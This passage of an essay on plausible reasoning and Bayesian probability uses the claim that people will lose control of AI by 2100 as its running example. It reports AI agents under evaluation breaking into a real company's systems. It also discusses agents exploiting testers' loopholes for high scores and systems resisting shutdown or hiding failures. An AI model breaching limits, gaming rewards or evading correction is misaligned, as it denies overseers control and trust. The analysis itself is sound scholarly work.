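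Pólya thought that two mathematicians with similar expertise could find a consequence of a conjecture equally plausible and still react differently when someone verified it. The formula allows this to some extent. If both gave the consequence a probability of 0.5, verifying it doubles the conjecture's probability for both, but one may go from 0.02 to 0.04 and the other from 0.4 to 0.8. Pólya attributed such differences to experience that nobody can fully write out. "A person has a background, a machine has not," he wrote, and he doubted that anyone could build a machine to draw plausible inferences. Others have tried to write formal rules for plausible inference, some without numbers. Billington (2026), in *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic*, proposes a logic that draws conclusions from facts and from statements that are usually true, without probabilities.

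Pólya had another reason for judging only the direction of the evidence, but it turned out to be a mistake. He tried to calculate how much the discovery of Neptune should have raised confidence in Newton's theory. A random point in the sky has about a 1 in 13,100 chance of lying within one degree of the predicted position, or 1 in 180 if one assumes that a new planet would lie in roughly the same plane as the others. Pólya used these figures for P(B). But A cannot be more probable than its consequence B, so Newton's theory would have had a probability of at most 1 in 180 before the discovery. That was absurd for a theory that had already passed so many tests, so Pólya went back to judging direction only.

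The physicist E. T. Jaynes found the error. The figures of 1 in 13,100 and 1 in 180 are the chances of finding a planet there if Newton's theory is false and a new planet exists somewhere, not the overall chance of finding it. Someone who gave Newton's theory a probability of 0.9 should have given the discovery a probability of at least 0.9. Using the 1 in 180 figure, the discovery would then have raised the theory's probability from 0.9 to about 0.9994. According to Jaynes, Pólya accepted the correction.

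This removes one of Pólya's arguments against numbers and leaves the others. Corfield describes these as fairly standard points, such as the difficulty of comparing very different conjectures and bodies of evidence, and the problems with treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. Equal treatment sometimes works well. Most people would give a 1 in 10 chance that an uncalculated digit of π is a 9, because there are ten digits and no known reason to prefer one. The loss-of-control claim has no comparable list of equally likely outcomes.

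In other cases, a rough idea of how large a probability is will be enough. The French Academy of Sciences stopped reading amateurs' methods for constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses, before anyone had proved that this was impossible. The probability that a submitted solution was correct was the probability that the construction was possible, multiplied by the probability that an unknown author would have found it if it was. Both were very small, so the Academy could safely ignore the submissions without calculating either.

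Pólya had declined to calculate probabilities in mathematics, but Lara and colleagues did so for AI. They used the fundamental pattern and Bayes' theorem to calculate an 83% probability that researchers will build AGI. Their evidence was seven milestones, including the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov and the Go program AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. They rated what each milestone showed about nine abilities, such as learning, creativity and initiative, using assumed values such as 50% for something merely possible and up to 75% for something a working system had shown to be feasible.

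That figure is the average of nine final probabilities, two of which stayed at their starting value of 50%. If AGI needs all nine abilities and they are independent, its probability is instead the product of the nine, about 14%. Pólya's patterns support only the weaker conclusion that each milestone made AGI somewhat more credible, with later milestones adding less where they resembled earlier ones.

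### A break-in as evidence

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had broken into a real company's systems in July while under evaluation. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on its own. Many people would take the break-in as support for the loss-of-control claim.

The fundamental pattern does not strictly apply, because the claim does not imply the break-in. People could keep every AI system under control until 2090 and lose control after that. A looser version does apply, in which B makes A more credible if B is more likely when A is true than when A is false. Break-ins seem at least somewhat more likely in a world where people are going to lose control, since safeguards probably fail more often there. If so, the July incident should make the claim more credible.

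The size of the increase depends on how likely such an incident was if the claim is false. Someone who expects developers to learn to control AI as engineers learned to prevent boiler explosions, by studying one failure after another, would have expected break-ins along the way, so this one should barely change their probability. Someone who had trusted the safeguards around AI tests would be much more surprised. Suppose both people start with a probability of 0.01 for the loss-of-control claim and think that such a break-in had a 0.9 chance of happening if the claim is true. If the first person gave it a 0.8 chance if the claim is false, their probability rises to only 0.011. If the second gave it 0.1, theirs rises to 0.083. Both probabilities rise, as Pólya would have predicted, but by very different amounts.

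The incident may also have a narrower explanation. Developers train agents to get high scores, and an agent may learn to use any route to one that its testers leave open. On this account, one such route led into a real company. A broader explanation is that highly capable agents tend to escape human control whatever safeguards people use. Both explanations predict the break-in, so it does not favour either, and whichever was more credible before July still is. Both gain credibility relative to the hypothesis that the safeguards around such tests always work, which the incident refutes.

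The lawn example applies here too. If investigators find that the testers left an easy route open, that route explains the break-in as the sprinkler explains the wet lawn, and the break-in then adds little support to the broader explanation. If they find that the agents had to defeat several well-designed barriers, the narrower explanation becomes less credible and, by the pattern for a refuted rival, the broader one becomes more credible.

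Later events could show more clearly which explanation is right. If developers close such routes and train agents not to look for others, break-ins should become rare if the narrower explanation is right and continue if the broader one is. Another break-in during the same sort of test would add little, just as checking another prism adds little support for Euler's conjecture. Similar behaviour from agents that manage a warehouse or trade shares would count for more, because their training and opportunities are different and the behaviour would be harder to blame on one badly built test.

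Pólya's pattern for a refuted ground applies to some people's reasons for denying the loss-of-control claim. If agents always stayed within sensible limits, and people never removed those limits, then people would keep control. That ground has been refuted, so anyone who denied the claim because of it should now find the denial less credible. Someone who was confident because developers could recover from failures has much less reason to reconsider.

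Some claims about what happens next fall into an order that everyone should accept:

1. AI agents under evaluation have broken into a real company's systems.
2. Agents will do something similar again after developers fix the weaknesses behind the July break-in.
3. No later fix will stop them for good.
4. No later fix will stop them for good, and as a result people will permanently lose control by 2100.

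The fourth claim implies the third, and the third implies the second, so nobody can consistently find a later claim more credible than an earlier one. The first is an observation, and the incident it describes probably made the other three more credible. But the order does not show whether the second is nearly certain or quite unlikely, or how much less credible the fourth is.

The loss-of-control claim has no fixed place on this list. It is at least as credible as the fourth claim, which describes one way for it to come true. But people could also lose control without any break-ins, for instance by handing more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer take them back. Someone who thinks this likely may rank the loss-of-control claim above the third claim, or even above the second. Pólya's patterns do not settle that ranking. They also do not rank the claim against an unrelated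 risk, such as an engineered pandemic, because no implication or shared evidence connects the two.

### When two pieces of evidence conflict

Suppose the laboratory tests in the earlier example now find no AI system trying to switch off its monitor. This result makes the loss-of-control claim less credible, while the break-in made it more credible. Pólya's patterns give the direction of each change but not the direction of their combined effect.

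With numbers, we could calculate the answer. In that example, a clean result had a likelihood ratio of one half. Assuming the two pieces of evidence are independent, a likelihood ratio of 3 for the break-in would give a combined ratio of 1.5, and the claim would end up more probable than it was at the start. If the break-in's ratio were only 1.5, the combined ratio would be 0.75, making the claim less probable. The answer depends on the strength of the evidence, which Pólya thought people could reasonably disagree about.

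Analogies often conflict in the same way. Engineers brought boiler explosions under control, which makes it somewhat more credible that developers will control AI. Settlers released rabbits in Australia and nobody has managed to get rid of them, which makes a permanent loss of control over AI somewhat more credible. A person can accept both analogies and still not know whether, taken together, they make loss of control more or less credible. They could argue that AI is more like rabbits than boilers because rabbits act for themselves, but Pólya's patterns contain no rule for how much that similarity should count.

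### Jaynes's reply

In the preface to *Probability Theory* (Jaynes 1995), Jaynes recalls that he began the book as lectures on Pólya's work. Pólya believed that his patterns resembled probability theory only qualitatively. Jaynes thought the resemblance was too complete to be only qualitative, and he found the missing step in a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox had published in 1946. Jaynes argued that if a person represents degrees of plausibility by real numbers and reasons consistently, the numbers have to follow the rules of probability. The argument uses no bets or long-run frequencies, so it applies to events that have never happened.

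Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, set out what Cox assumed. Write pl(A | C) for the plausibility of A to someone who knows C. Cox's starting point is that this is a single real number, which one can take to lie between 0 for a false claim and 1 for a true one. He then assumes that two functions, F and S, are enough to combine and negate claims:

$$pl(A\text{ and }B\mid C)=F\big(pl(A\mid B\text{ and }C),\;pl(B\mid C)\big)$$

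$$pl(\text{not }A\mid C)=S\big(pl(A\mid C)\big)$$

An employer judging whether an applicant is both available and qualified can first judge how plausible it is that she is available, then how plausible it is that she is qualified if she is available. Cox assumes that these two numbers alone determine how plausible it is that she is both, and F is the function that combines them. Similarly, S takes the plausibility of a claim and gives the plausibility of its denial, so equally plausible claims must have equally plausible denials.

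A person can calculate the plausibility of three claims together by joining the first two and then adding the third, or by joining the last two and then adding the first. Consistency requires the same answer both ways:

$$F(x,F(y,z))=F(F(x,y),z)$$

Multiplication has this property, and so do some other functions. Cox assumed that the equation holds for all numbers between 0 and 1, and that F and S change smoothly with their inputs. From these assumptions he proved that one can always convert plausibilities to probabilities by relabelling the scale so that F becomes ordinary multiplication and S(x) becomes 1 − x.

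The relabelling matters because the original numbers need not look like probabilities. Suppose someone always reports the square of a probability, giving 0.25 where a Bayesian gives 0.5 and 0.81 where a Bayesian gives 0.9. Their numbers for a claim and its denial do not add up to 1, but this person ranks every claim in the same order as the Bayesian, and taking square roots recovers the Bayesian's probabilities. On Jaynes's view, a follower of Pólya with a complete and consistent measure of credibility would be using rescaled probabilities, and could work out the combined effect of the break-in and the clean test.

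Like the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem limits how a person's numbers relate to each other but does not determine what those numbers are. It cannot show whether the break-in had a likelihood ratio of 3 or 1.5. It also applies only if credibility is represented by single real numbers, which Pólya had not agreed to.

### Halpern's counterexample

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern showed that Cox's theorem also requires assumptions beyond consistency. He described a model with only a few possible events in which plausibilities satisfy Cox's basic requirements but no relabelling turns them into probabilities.

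This is possible because consistency only requires the equation for F to hold for numbers that somebody actually has to combine. A person whose only opinions are about the loss-of-control claim and its denial never has to join three separate claims, so the two ways of joining them never come up. With a few more claims, only some combinations come up. Cox ruled out such gaps by assuming that F works for every number between 0 and 1, as if there were always claims with those plausibilities to combine. Someone who ranks a dozen scenarios has no obvious reason to accept this assumption.

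The mathematician Jeff Paris stated the missing assumption explicitly, which is that for any three plausibility values, there are claims whose plausibilities come as close to them as one likes. Arnborg and Sjödin propose a weaker assumption called refinability. If a person can judge one claim to have a certain plausibility, it must be possible to add a new claim with the same plausibility anywhere else in the model, independent of other additions, without changing existing judgements. For example, someone who thinks that a train has a certain plausibility of being late could split the loss-of-control claim into the case where that train is late and the case where it is not. Coin tosses would also work. They argue that if adding such a claim produces a contradiction, the original judgements were flawed.

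If refinability holds and all plausibilities lie on one ordered scale, Cox's conclusion holds for models with finitely many plausibility values. Arnborg and Sjödin found another counterexample among models with infinitely many, so they allowed infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. The repaired theorem is strong because it seems harmless to assume that we can imagine one more unrelated event. Anyone who refuses to put plausibilities on a single scale can still reject it.

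Arnborg and Sjödin offer a different result for that person. If some claims cannot be compared, a set of probability distributions can represent the person's plausibilities, and one claim is more plausible than another only if it is more probable in every distribution in the set. The result needs a further assumption. They admitted that they had no compelling argument for it, although a section they added later gives it some support.

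Such a set fits Pólya's view quite closely. Suppose someone will say only that the probability of the loss-of-control claim is between 0.001 and 0.25. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 moves the lower end to 0.003 and the upper end to 0.5. Every probability in the set goes up, but by different amounts, so only the direction of the change is clear. Suppose the set also includes different views about how strong the evidence is. After the break-in and the clean test, some probabilities in the set are higher than before and others are lower, and the person cannot say whether the claim has become more plausible overall. A Bayesian could reply that the person should narrow the set, but none of these theorems shows how.

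Jaynes did not expect numbers to settle disputes between scientific theories. After correcting Pólya's calculation about Neptune, he wrote that scientists face such complicated situations that "there is little hope of applying Bayes' theorem to give quantitative results". He thought their common sense was good enough for the reasoning, and that the hard part was coming up with new hypotheses that fit the facts better. Once someone does, he wrote, the evidence for the new theory usually becomes so strong that nobody needs probability theory to judge it. That is less reassuring for the loss-of-control claim, because the evidence might become that strong only after people had lost control.

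## The analytic method: weighing arguments for and against a hypothesis

Jaynes thought the hard part of science was coming up with new hypotheses. Carlo Cellucci, a philosopher at Sapienza University of Rome, puts that step at the centre of his account of inquiry, which he calls the analytic method. He traces the method back to Plato and to earlier Greek mathematicians and doctors, and he holds that no hypothesis is ever beyond question.

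### From a problem to a hypothesis

An inquirer starts with a problem and looks for a hypothesis that would be enough to solve it. Deduction only draws out what the premises already contain, so the inquirer has to find the hypothesis by fallible kinds of inference, such as induction, analogy, generalisation or metaphor. If the arguments for the hypothesis are stronger than those against it, the inquirer keeps it for the time being. The hypothesis then becomes a new problem, and the inquirer looks for another hypothesis to explain why it holds.

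In *Evidence Amalgamation, Plausibility, and Cancer Research*, the philosophers Marta Bertolaso and Fabio Sterpetti repeat an example that Cellucci takes from Hippocrates of Chios, who wanted to show that a certain crescent has the same area as a triangle. The figure starts with a right-angled triangle with two equal short sides. A large semicircle on the long side passes through the opposite corner, and a smaller semicircle on one of the short sides faces outwards. The crescent is the part of the small semicircle that lies outside the large one.

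Hippocrates hypothesized that the areas of circles are proportional to the squares of their diameters. By Pythagoras' theorem, the square on the long side is twice the square on a short side, so, given the hypothesis, half of the large semicircle has the same area as the small one. Both contain the thin sliver between the short side and the large arc. Removing it turns the small semicircle into the crescent and half of the large semicircle into half of the triangle, so the crescent and the half-triangle have equal areas. Hippocrates then had the new problem of finding a reason to believe his hypothesis about circles.

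The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed the same course. Kenneth Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura's hypothesis about elliptic curves. That hypothesis became the problem to solve, and Andrew Wiles proved enough of it, with ideas from several other fields, to establish the theorem.

In *Knowledge, Plausibility, and Common Sense*, a chapter of his book *Rethinking Knowledge*, Cellucci argues that science should aim at plausible hypotheses rather than truth. He considers a hypothesis plausible if the arguments for it are stronger than those against it "on the basis of the existing knowledge". His reason, given in *Knowledge, Truth and Plausibility* (2014), is that no concept of truth comes with a test for recognising truths, so scientists would generally be unable to tell if they had reached one.

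Sterpetti and Bertolaso set out Cellucci's test for plausibility in *The Pursuit of Knowledge and the Problem of the Unconceived Alternatives*. The inquirer deduces conclusions from the hypothesis, checks that they do not contradict each other, and compares them with observations, experiments and other hypotheses that are already plausible, to see whether the arguments for the hypothesis are stronger than those against it. A hypothesis that fails goes on a waiting list, because new data may revive it. A hypothesis that passes may also fail later. For example, Europeans reasonably found "All swans are white" plausible before 1697, because every swan they had seen was white. It became implausible that year, when they came across black swans in Western Australia.

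### Probabilities without a list of cases

Sterpetti and Bertolaso argue that nobody can give objective probabilities to hypotheses at the edge of knowledge. They start from Laplace's definition of probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. A die has six known faces, but a scientist who faces a new phenomenon has no list of all the possible explanations, and so no denominator. Since scientists still routinely judge explanations plausible or implausible, Sterpetti and Bertolaso infer that plausibility must differ from probability.

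Sterpetti and Bertolaso use "objective" to mean a probability that the world itself fixes, with every possible case included. A Bayesian can accept their argument with little loss, because a credence doesn't have to be objective in that sense. Karnofsky, for example, put his credence in self-driving cars between 0.2 and 0.8 without counting cases. Sterpetti and Bertolaso themselves accept that estimated probabilities can work well in practice, just as people built ships that floated long before anyone could explain why.

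They also argue that if probabilities were objective, inquirers could take the most probable hypothesis to be true, and science would be almost certain, which it is not. This argument is weaker, because the most probable hypothesis in a complete list could still have a probability of only 0.4.

Their best argument is that a person has to choose a framework for calculating a probability before calculating it. Assigning probabilities to the different frameworks would require a further framework, and so on without end, so at some point the person has to choose by weighing reasons. Laplace's rule, for example, does not determine whether to apply it to the record of computers or the record of our species. The reason for setting aside most of human history is that it contains no AI systems, which is an argument of the kind Cellucci describes.

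Bertolaso and Sterpetti find the same thing in cancer research, where one theory traces cancer to mutations and a rival traces it to disturbed tissue organisation. Some researchers hope that enough genetic data and good enough statistical software will make up for the lack of an agreed theory. Bertolaso and Sterpetti doubt this, because the software's designers have to build theoretical assumptions into it.

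A Bayesian might object that anyone who judges by plausibility will break the rules of probability and so be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Sterpetti and Bertolaso reply, following the philosopher John Pollock, that how good someone's reasons are for a belief is a different question from whether betting on it would pay. This is a good reply for someone who only assesses arguments, but it is less useful to a government that has to spend money based on them, since its spending is a kind of bet.

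### The best of a bad lot

A ranking can also mislead if the list of hypotheses is incomplete. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out in 1989 that people can compare only the hypotheses that someone has proposed, so the one they choose "may well be the best of a bad lot". To conclude that the top-ranked hypothesis is probably true, they must already believe that the list probably includes the true one. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford added historical evidence that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to the theories of their day, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives.

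After the discovery of Neptune, astronomers still could not explain why Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another unseen planet, later called Vulcan. Others suggested a belt of small bodies or a slight change to Newton's law. Physicists now explain the discrepancy with Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915. Nobody had proposed that theory in the 1860s, so even the most careful ranking of the hypotheses available then would have put a wrong one first.

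Cellucci's method gives some protection against this. A hypothesis is plausible only if the arguments for it are stronger than the arguments against it, and the highest-ranked of several poor hypotheses may fail that test. Vulcan would probably have passed it in 1860, though, because the same reasoning had just succeeded with Neptune. Sterpetti and Bertolaso would reply that acceptance is always provisional, and that astronomers could drop Vulcan when a better explanation appeared. That is a good answer for astronomy, where half a century of error about Mercury did little harm, but with a catastrophic risk the better hypothesis may arrive too late to be useful.

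The loss-of-control claim is less exposed to the bad-lot problem than Vulcan was, because either the claim or its denial must be true. But people may have failed to think of particular ways of losing or keeping control, so a list that ranks a sudden takeover above a gradual handover of decisions may leave out the scenario that happens. Unknown dangers count in favour of the claim itself and unknown safeguards count against it, and nobody can tell which are more numerous.

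### Six arguments about losing control

Applied to AI, the method starts with the question of whether people will still be able to correct AI systems or switch them off in 2100. The loss-of-control claim is one hypothesis about this. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that people can't prove or disprove such futures and can only judge how plausible they are.

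The claim has to be free of contradiction before anyone weighs the arguments for and against it. A system clever enough to outwit everyone could know exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, as a dishonest employee does. The claim therefore does not require the system to misunderstand its makers, which a critic might find contradictory in a system that clever.

One argument for the claim is that a system with almost any long-term goal is more likely to reach it if nobody switches the system off or changes the goal. This argument is strong for systems that pursue such goals single-mindedly, but weaker for the systems people will actually build, because nobody knows whether training will produce such goals.

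Supporters can also cite the July break-in, which is direct evidence that agents sometimes get past the limits people set for them. But people discovered and investigated it, so it was far from a permanent loss of control.

A third argument is that companies and armies that let AI systems decide quickly may beat those that wait for human approval. People might then give up control a little at a time, without ever choosing to. They have become dependent on other technologies in this way, and no large city could now manage without electricity. But people still run the power grid, so it is possible to depend on a technology without losing control of it.

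On the other side, AI systems depend on people for chips, buildings and electricity. Bareis and colleagues complain that few of the papers they reviewed pay attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. The argument from physical dependence is very strong for present systems but weaker for 2100, because machines may run much of the supply chain by then.

Sceptics can add that engineers usually learn from failures, as they did with boiler explosions. This argument is convincing when people can see the failures and survive them, but it would not apply to a system that hid its failures until it was too late to correct them.

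Another argument against the claim is that, as worded, it requires a permanent loss of control. If people regained control after twenty years, the claim would be false. Many dictatorships that once looked permanent have fallen, often after a ruler died or the army changed sides. But an AI system need not grow old and may not depend on human soldiers, so this precedent is weaker evidence against the claim than it first seems.

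Some common objections do not belong in the comparison because they do not bear on whether the claim is true. Critics may be right that talk of losing control draws attention and money away from present harms, such as monopolies and the use of AI to police vulnerable groups, but that would not make the claim less likely. Many papers in the review define dangerous AI by consciousness or self-awareness without showing that machines will have either. Rejecting those papers removes weak arguments for the claim but adds no arguments against it. Bareis and colleagues also left out of the review the blogs and books that they acknowledge dominate this debate, and they ran their search in September 2024, long before the break-in. Their findings are evidence about the academic papers of that time, and the strongest case for the claim may be in other sources.

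All three arguments for the claim support the idea that people could start to lose control more strongly than the idea that the loss would be permanent and would happen by 2100. The claim therefore goes on the waiting list. A weaker hypothesis, that developers cannot yet guarantee that capable agents will stay within their limits, passes easily because the break-in supports it directly and none of the three arguments against the larger claim counts against it. The next problem is to explain why developers cannot guarantee this. One possible explanation, which researchers can test, is that training rewards agents for any route to a high score.

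Someone else could weigh the same six arguments and call the loss-of-control claim plausible, perhaps because they expect competition to put machines in charge of power stations and chip factories well before 2100. The method does not show which assessment is right. Putting the claim on the waiting list also does not mean it is safe to ignore. Someone who gives it a probability of 0.2 would normally think the arguments against it are stronger, but a one in five chance of permanently losing control would still be alarming.

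### None of the above

Bayesians deal with unconceived alternatives by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if every hypothesis on the list is false. The catch-all also affects how much a finding should change the probability of a listed hypothesis. That change depends partly on how likely the finding would be if the hypothesis were false, and that likelihood is an average over every alternative, including those nobody has thought of.

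Suppose someone is considering why the July break-in happened. They give 0.5 to the narrow explanation, that agents learned to take any route their testers left open, and 0.25 to the broad one, that capable agents tend to escape whatever safeguards people use. They leave 0.25 for "none of the above". They also think that the break-in had a 0.4 chance of happening on either named explanation. The result depends on how likely it was if neither is right:

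| Explanation | Before the break-in | After it, if the catch-all gave it a 0.04 chance | After it, if the catch-all gave it a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Broad | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| None of the above | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The philosopher Wesley Salmon, whom Sterpetti and Bertolaso quote, called finding this chance "utterly intractable" because it would require predicting the future of science. He proposed comparing only the hypotheses that people have already thought of. In the table, the narrow explanation stays twice as probable as the broad one whatever values the catch-all is given, so the two can be compared reliably. But this comparison doesn't show whether the narrow explanation is more likely than not. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom adds that there is no established connection between beating the known rivals and being close to the truth.

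This result partly supports rankings, because we can put the named explanations in order without knowing anything about the unnamed ones. It also gives Bayesians something more informative than a ranking, because they can still say that one named explanation is twice as probable as another.

The share of 0.25 for the catch-all still needs a basis, and the best one is a track record. If air-accident investigators found that their first list of possible causes had missed the real one in a tenth of past cases, they could reasonably reserve 0.1 next time. Statisticians use a similar method to estimate the chance of finding a new species. If 10 of the 200 moths in a naturalist's trap are each the only one of their species there, the chance that the next moth belongs to a species not yet caught is roughly 10 in 200, or 5%. Nobody has a comparable record of explanations for the behaviour of advanced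 AI. A Bayesian can choose a share and defend it, or try several shares and report how much the answer changes. Both approaches are better than leaving the share at zero, although the number still isn't objective.

The same difficulty affects the loss-of-control claim, even though the claim and its denial cover every possibility. The denial is a catch-all that includes every future in which people keep control. This is partly why one sensible person could give the break-in a 0.8 chance of happening if the claim is false, while another could give it a 0.1 chance.

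### Comparing arguments without a scale

The philosopher Colin Howson objected that judgements of plausibility are likely to depend on context, or to be simply subjective, unless something objective, such as probability, backs them up. It is hard to see how the arguments on one side can outweigh those on the other if nobody can say how strong any of them is.

People can often rank arguments by strength without measuring how strong each one is. Fox, in *Strong & Weak Methods*, left "stronger" open to different definitions, but suggested preferring direct evidence to indirect, and general principles to special cases. These rules can conflict. The first favours the break-in, which is direct evidence from a special case, while the second favours the claim that engineers learn from failures, which is a general principle with only indirect support for AI.

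Logicians have worked out more exact procedures. In Billington's *Principles and Examples of Plausible Reasoning and Propositional Plausible Logic* (2017), a claim is acceptable if some evidence supports it and all the evidence against it is defeated. A rule supporting the claim can defeat a weaker opposing rule. For example, shops in a town usually close on public holidays, but its bakeries usually open. If the rule about bakeries takes priority because it is more specific, a visitor can conclude that a bakery will be open on a holiday. The logic has five non-numerical levels of confidence.

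The visitor only needs to know which rule takes priority. The six arguments about AI have no agreed order of priority, and an order alone would not show whether three modest arguments outweigh one strong one. Sterpetti and Bertolaso accept that no mechanical procedure can settle such questions. They deny that this makes the answers arbitrary, because a person still has to give reasons and respond to objections. They also point out that Howson himself thought prior probabilities depend on an arbitrary or subjective decision.

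Both sides rely on judgement, but a Bayesian needs it only to choose the inputs, which the rules of probability then combine. Cellucci's inquirer also needs it to combine the arguments. Two people using his method could therefore agree about the strength of every argument, reach opposite verdicts, and have no way to find out where their reasoning diverged.

### Twelve meanings of "plausible"

Dahlman (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be «Plausible»?*, makes a more direct case against separating plausibility from probability. Dahlman, a law professor at Lund University, was responding to legal scholars such as Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who hold that plausibility cannot be reduced to probability. He found twelve meanings of "plausible" in writing about legal evidence and defined each of them in terms of probability. Six are basic:

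| "Plausible" as | Dahlman's definition |
|---|---|
| possible | the probability is above 0 |
| a degree of probability | "very plausible" means "very probable" |
| eligible | the probability is clearly above 0 but below 0.5 |
| probable | the probability is above 0.5 but well below 1 |
| front-runner | no other hypothesis under consideration is as probable |
| predictive | the evidence was almost certain to appear if the hypothesis is true |

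The other six are variants of eligible, probable and front-runner. Three are for first impressions based on general knowledge, and three are for judgements that further evidence has a considerable chance of overturning.

Dahlman shows how easily these meanings lead to confusion. Hylke Jellema imagined a murder on a small island. The suspect has a medical condition that makes him an unlikely killer, but the police establish that nobody else had the opportunity. Jellema called the man's guilt highly probable but implausible, and concluded that a court following Allen's theory might have to acquit him. Dahlman suspects that Allen would convict, because no plausible account remains in which the man is innocent. Jellema used "implausible" to describe a first impression, and Allen probably meant something else by the word.

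This is a good reason to say which meaning one intends, but it does not show that everyone who calls a hypothesis plausible has a probability in mind, or where they would get one. Dahlman also limited his search to legal evidence and says his list may be incomplete.

A claim can be plausible in Cellucci's sense without being probable. An astronomer in 1860 could have thought the arguments for Vulcan were stronger than those against it and still given it a probability below 0.5, because so many good explanations had failed before. Cellucci's meaning is closer to "front-runner", in the sense of one that further evidence might overturn. But when the only options are a claim and its denial, the front-runner is whichever has a probability above 0.5. Anyone who calls the loss-of-control claim plausible in Cellucci's sense and still gives it a probability of 0.1 would have to explain what besides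 the arguments they weighed makes the number so low.

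## The case for withholding numbers that no method supports

Suppose a juror says there is an 80% chance that the defendant is guilty. Someone could object that guilt has no probability, because the defendant either did it or did not. Someone else could accept that the juror has a credence but doubt its value, because the juror has no method for telling 80% from 50%. A lawyer might add that a court should not convict on such a number, however the juror arrived at it.

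Opponents of assigning a probability to the loss-of-control claim object that no such number exists, that no such number is reliable, and that no such number should drive public policy. They often treat these three objections as one, although each needs its own argument.

### Probabilities without a dataset

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, makes the most sweeping objection in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. He argues that a probability has to come from measurements, and that people who substitute beliefs for data claim knowledge they do not have. One estimate he criticizes is a 10% chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe.

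Masrani takes his main argument from Karl Popper, the philosopher who founded critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and then look for faults in them. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict future discoveries by scientific methods, because predicting a discovery would mean already knowing it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history by those methods. Masrani extends this conclusion to probabilities because, like Sterpetti and Bertolaso, he thinks nobody can assign them without a full list of the possibilities.

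He exempts conditional predictions. In his view, an engineer may predict what an AI agent will do if its developers remove a particular safeguard, but nobody can say how likely people are to lose control of AI by 2100.

This argument would also rule out probabilities that are useful in practice. Whether a woman of 30 will live to 90 depends partly on medicines that nobody has invented yet, but life insurers estimate the probability well enough to stay in business. They have tables of past deaths, which Masrani would accept as measurements, but applying those tables to the next 60 years requires judging that new discoveries will not change the figures too much. Dependence on future knowledge makes a forecast less reliable, but it does not make a probability impossible. The loss of reliability is much greater for forecasts about AI, where the outcome depends heavily on what researchers discover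 and how governments respond.

A Bayesian can also reply that someone who assigns a credence of 0.3 does not claim to know the future. Masrani answers that credences without data are arbitrary. He asks why anyone should listen to AI experts about the end of humanity rather than to theologians, who have studied the subject for longer. That is a reasonable question, but it is about whose numbers are reliable.

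In *The Credence Assumption* (2021), Masrani adds that the Dutch book argument and Cox's theorem both assume a single number for every belief, and that people are free to reject this assumption. That is true, as the example of the cautious bettor showed, but it does not follow that a number would be meaningless if someone gave one.

Masrani also doubts that anyone decides by calculating expected value, that is, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. To choose between tea and coffee this way, a person must first pick the options, list the consequences and settle on a probability that the tea will burn their mouth. Making those choices by calculation too would start an endless regress, like the one that arises in choosing a framework for probabilities. This shows that people cannot decide by calculation alone. It is a weaker reason to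 avoid calculation altogether, because an accountant also has to decide what to count before adding it up, and the total is still useful.

Masrani would act on the best available explanation, after exposing it to criticism, instead of using probabilities. His correOspondent Mauricio thought this reckless if the second-best explanation implied serious danger. Masrani answered that averaging two rival theories doesn't produce a better one, or physicists would average quantum mechanics and general relativity. But caution does not require averaging theories. A doctor who thinks a patient probably has flu may still give antibiotics in case it is meningitis, because untreated meningitis could be fatal. To decide sensibly, she needs at least a rough idea of how likely meningitis is, and Masrani's method doesn't provide one.

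Narayanan and Kapoor have come close to Masrani's position. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk "not meaningful", in a passage that *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes. They make a weaker claim in their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events and say that better evidence could in theory make the AI estimates usable, though they do not expect it.

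### The collider and the lottery

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the dangers of AI, often advises against giving probabilities even though he is a Bayesian. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities* (2008), he argues that "Numbers should come from numbers." He says the laws of probability always apply, but the correct calculation is often too hard for people to do. Someone trying to catch a ball, for example, should not work out a probability for each place it could land. He adds that the brain has its own ways of handling uncertainty, and a number invented on the spot may be worse than the feeling it replaces.

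A conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider used much the same reasoning as Ord and colleagues. The speaker put the chance of an error in the safety papers at 1 in 1,000 or more, and the chance that the collider would destroy the world if those papers were wrong at 1 in 1,000 or more. Multiplying the two gives a risk of at least 1 in a million.

Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument if it had been made without numbers, as a statement that the papers could be wrong and that nobody knows what would happen if they were. He objected to the figures because they made shaky reasoning look authoritative. They could also lead people to think that one more physics paper would lower the risk enough to proceed, when the same doubt would apply to that paper. He preferred to debate a general rule, such as a ban on every physics experiment whose safety arguments are less than certain. People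 who consider the general rule are more likely to remember relevant cases from history and to notice what else the rule would forbid.

Yudkowsky then compared the collider with an imaginary lottery machine that has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He found the machine much more alarming, which ranks the two risks without giving the collider a number. But he also admitted that he could not make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. If he would be wrong more often than that, he should put the probability of disaster above one in a million and rank the collider as more dangerous than the machine.

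He did not resolve the contradiction. He wrote that someone who finds that two maps disagree gains nothing by quickly redrawing one to match the other, since both could then be wrong.

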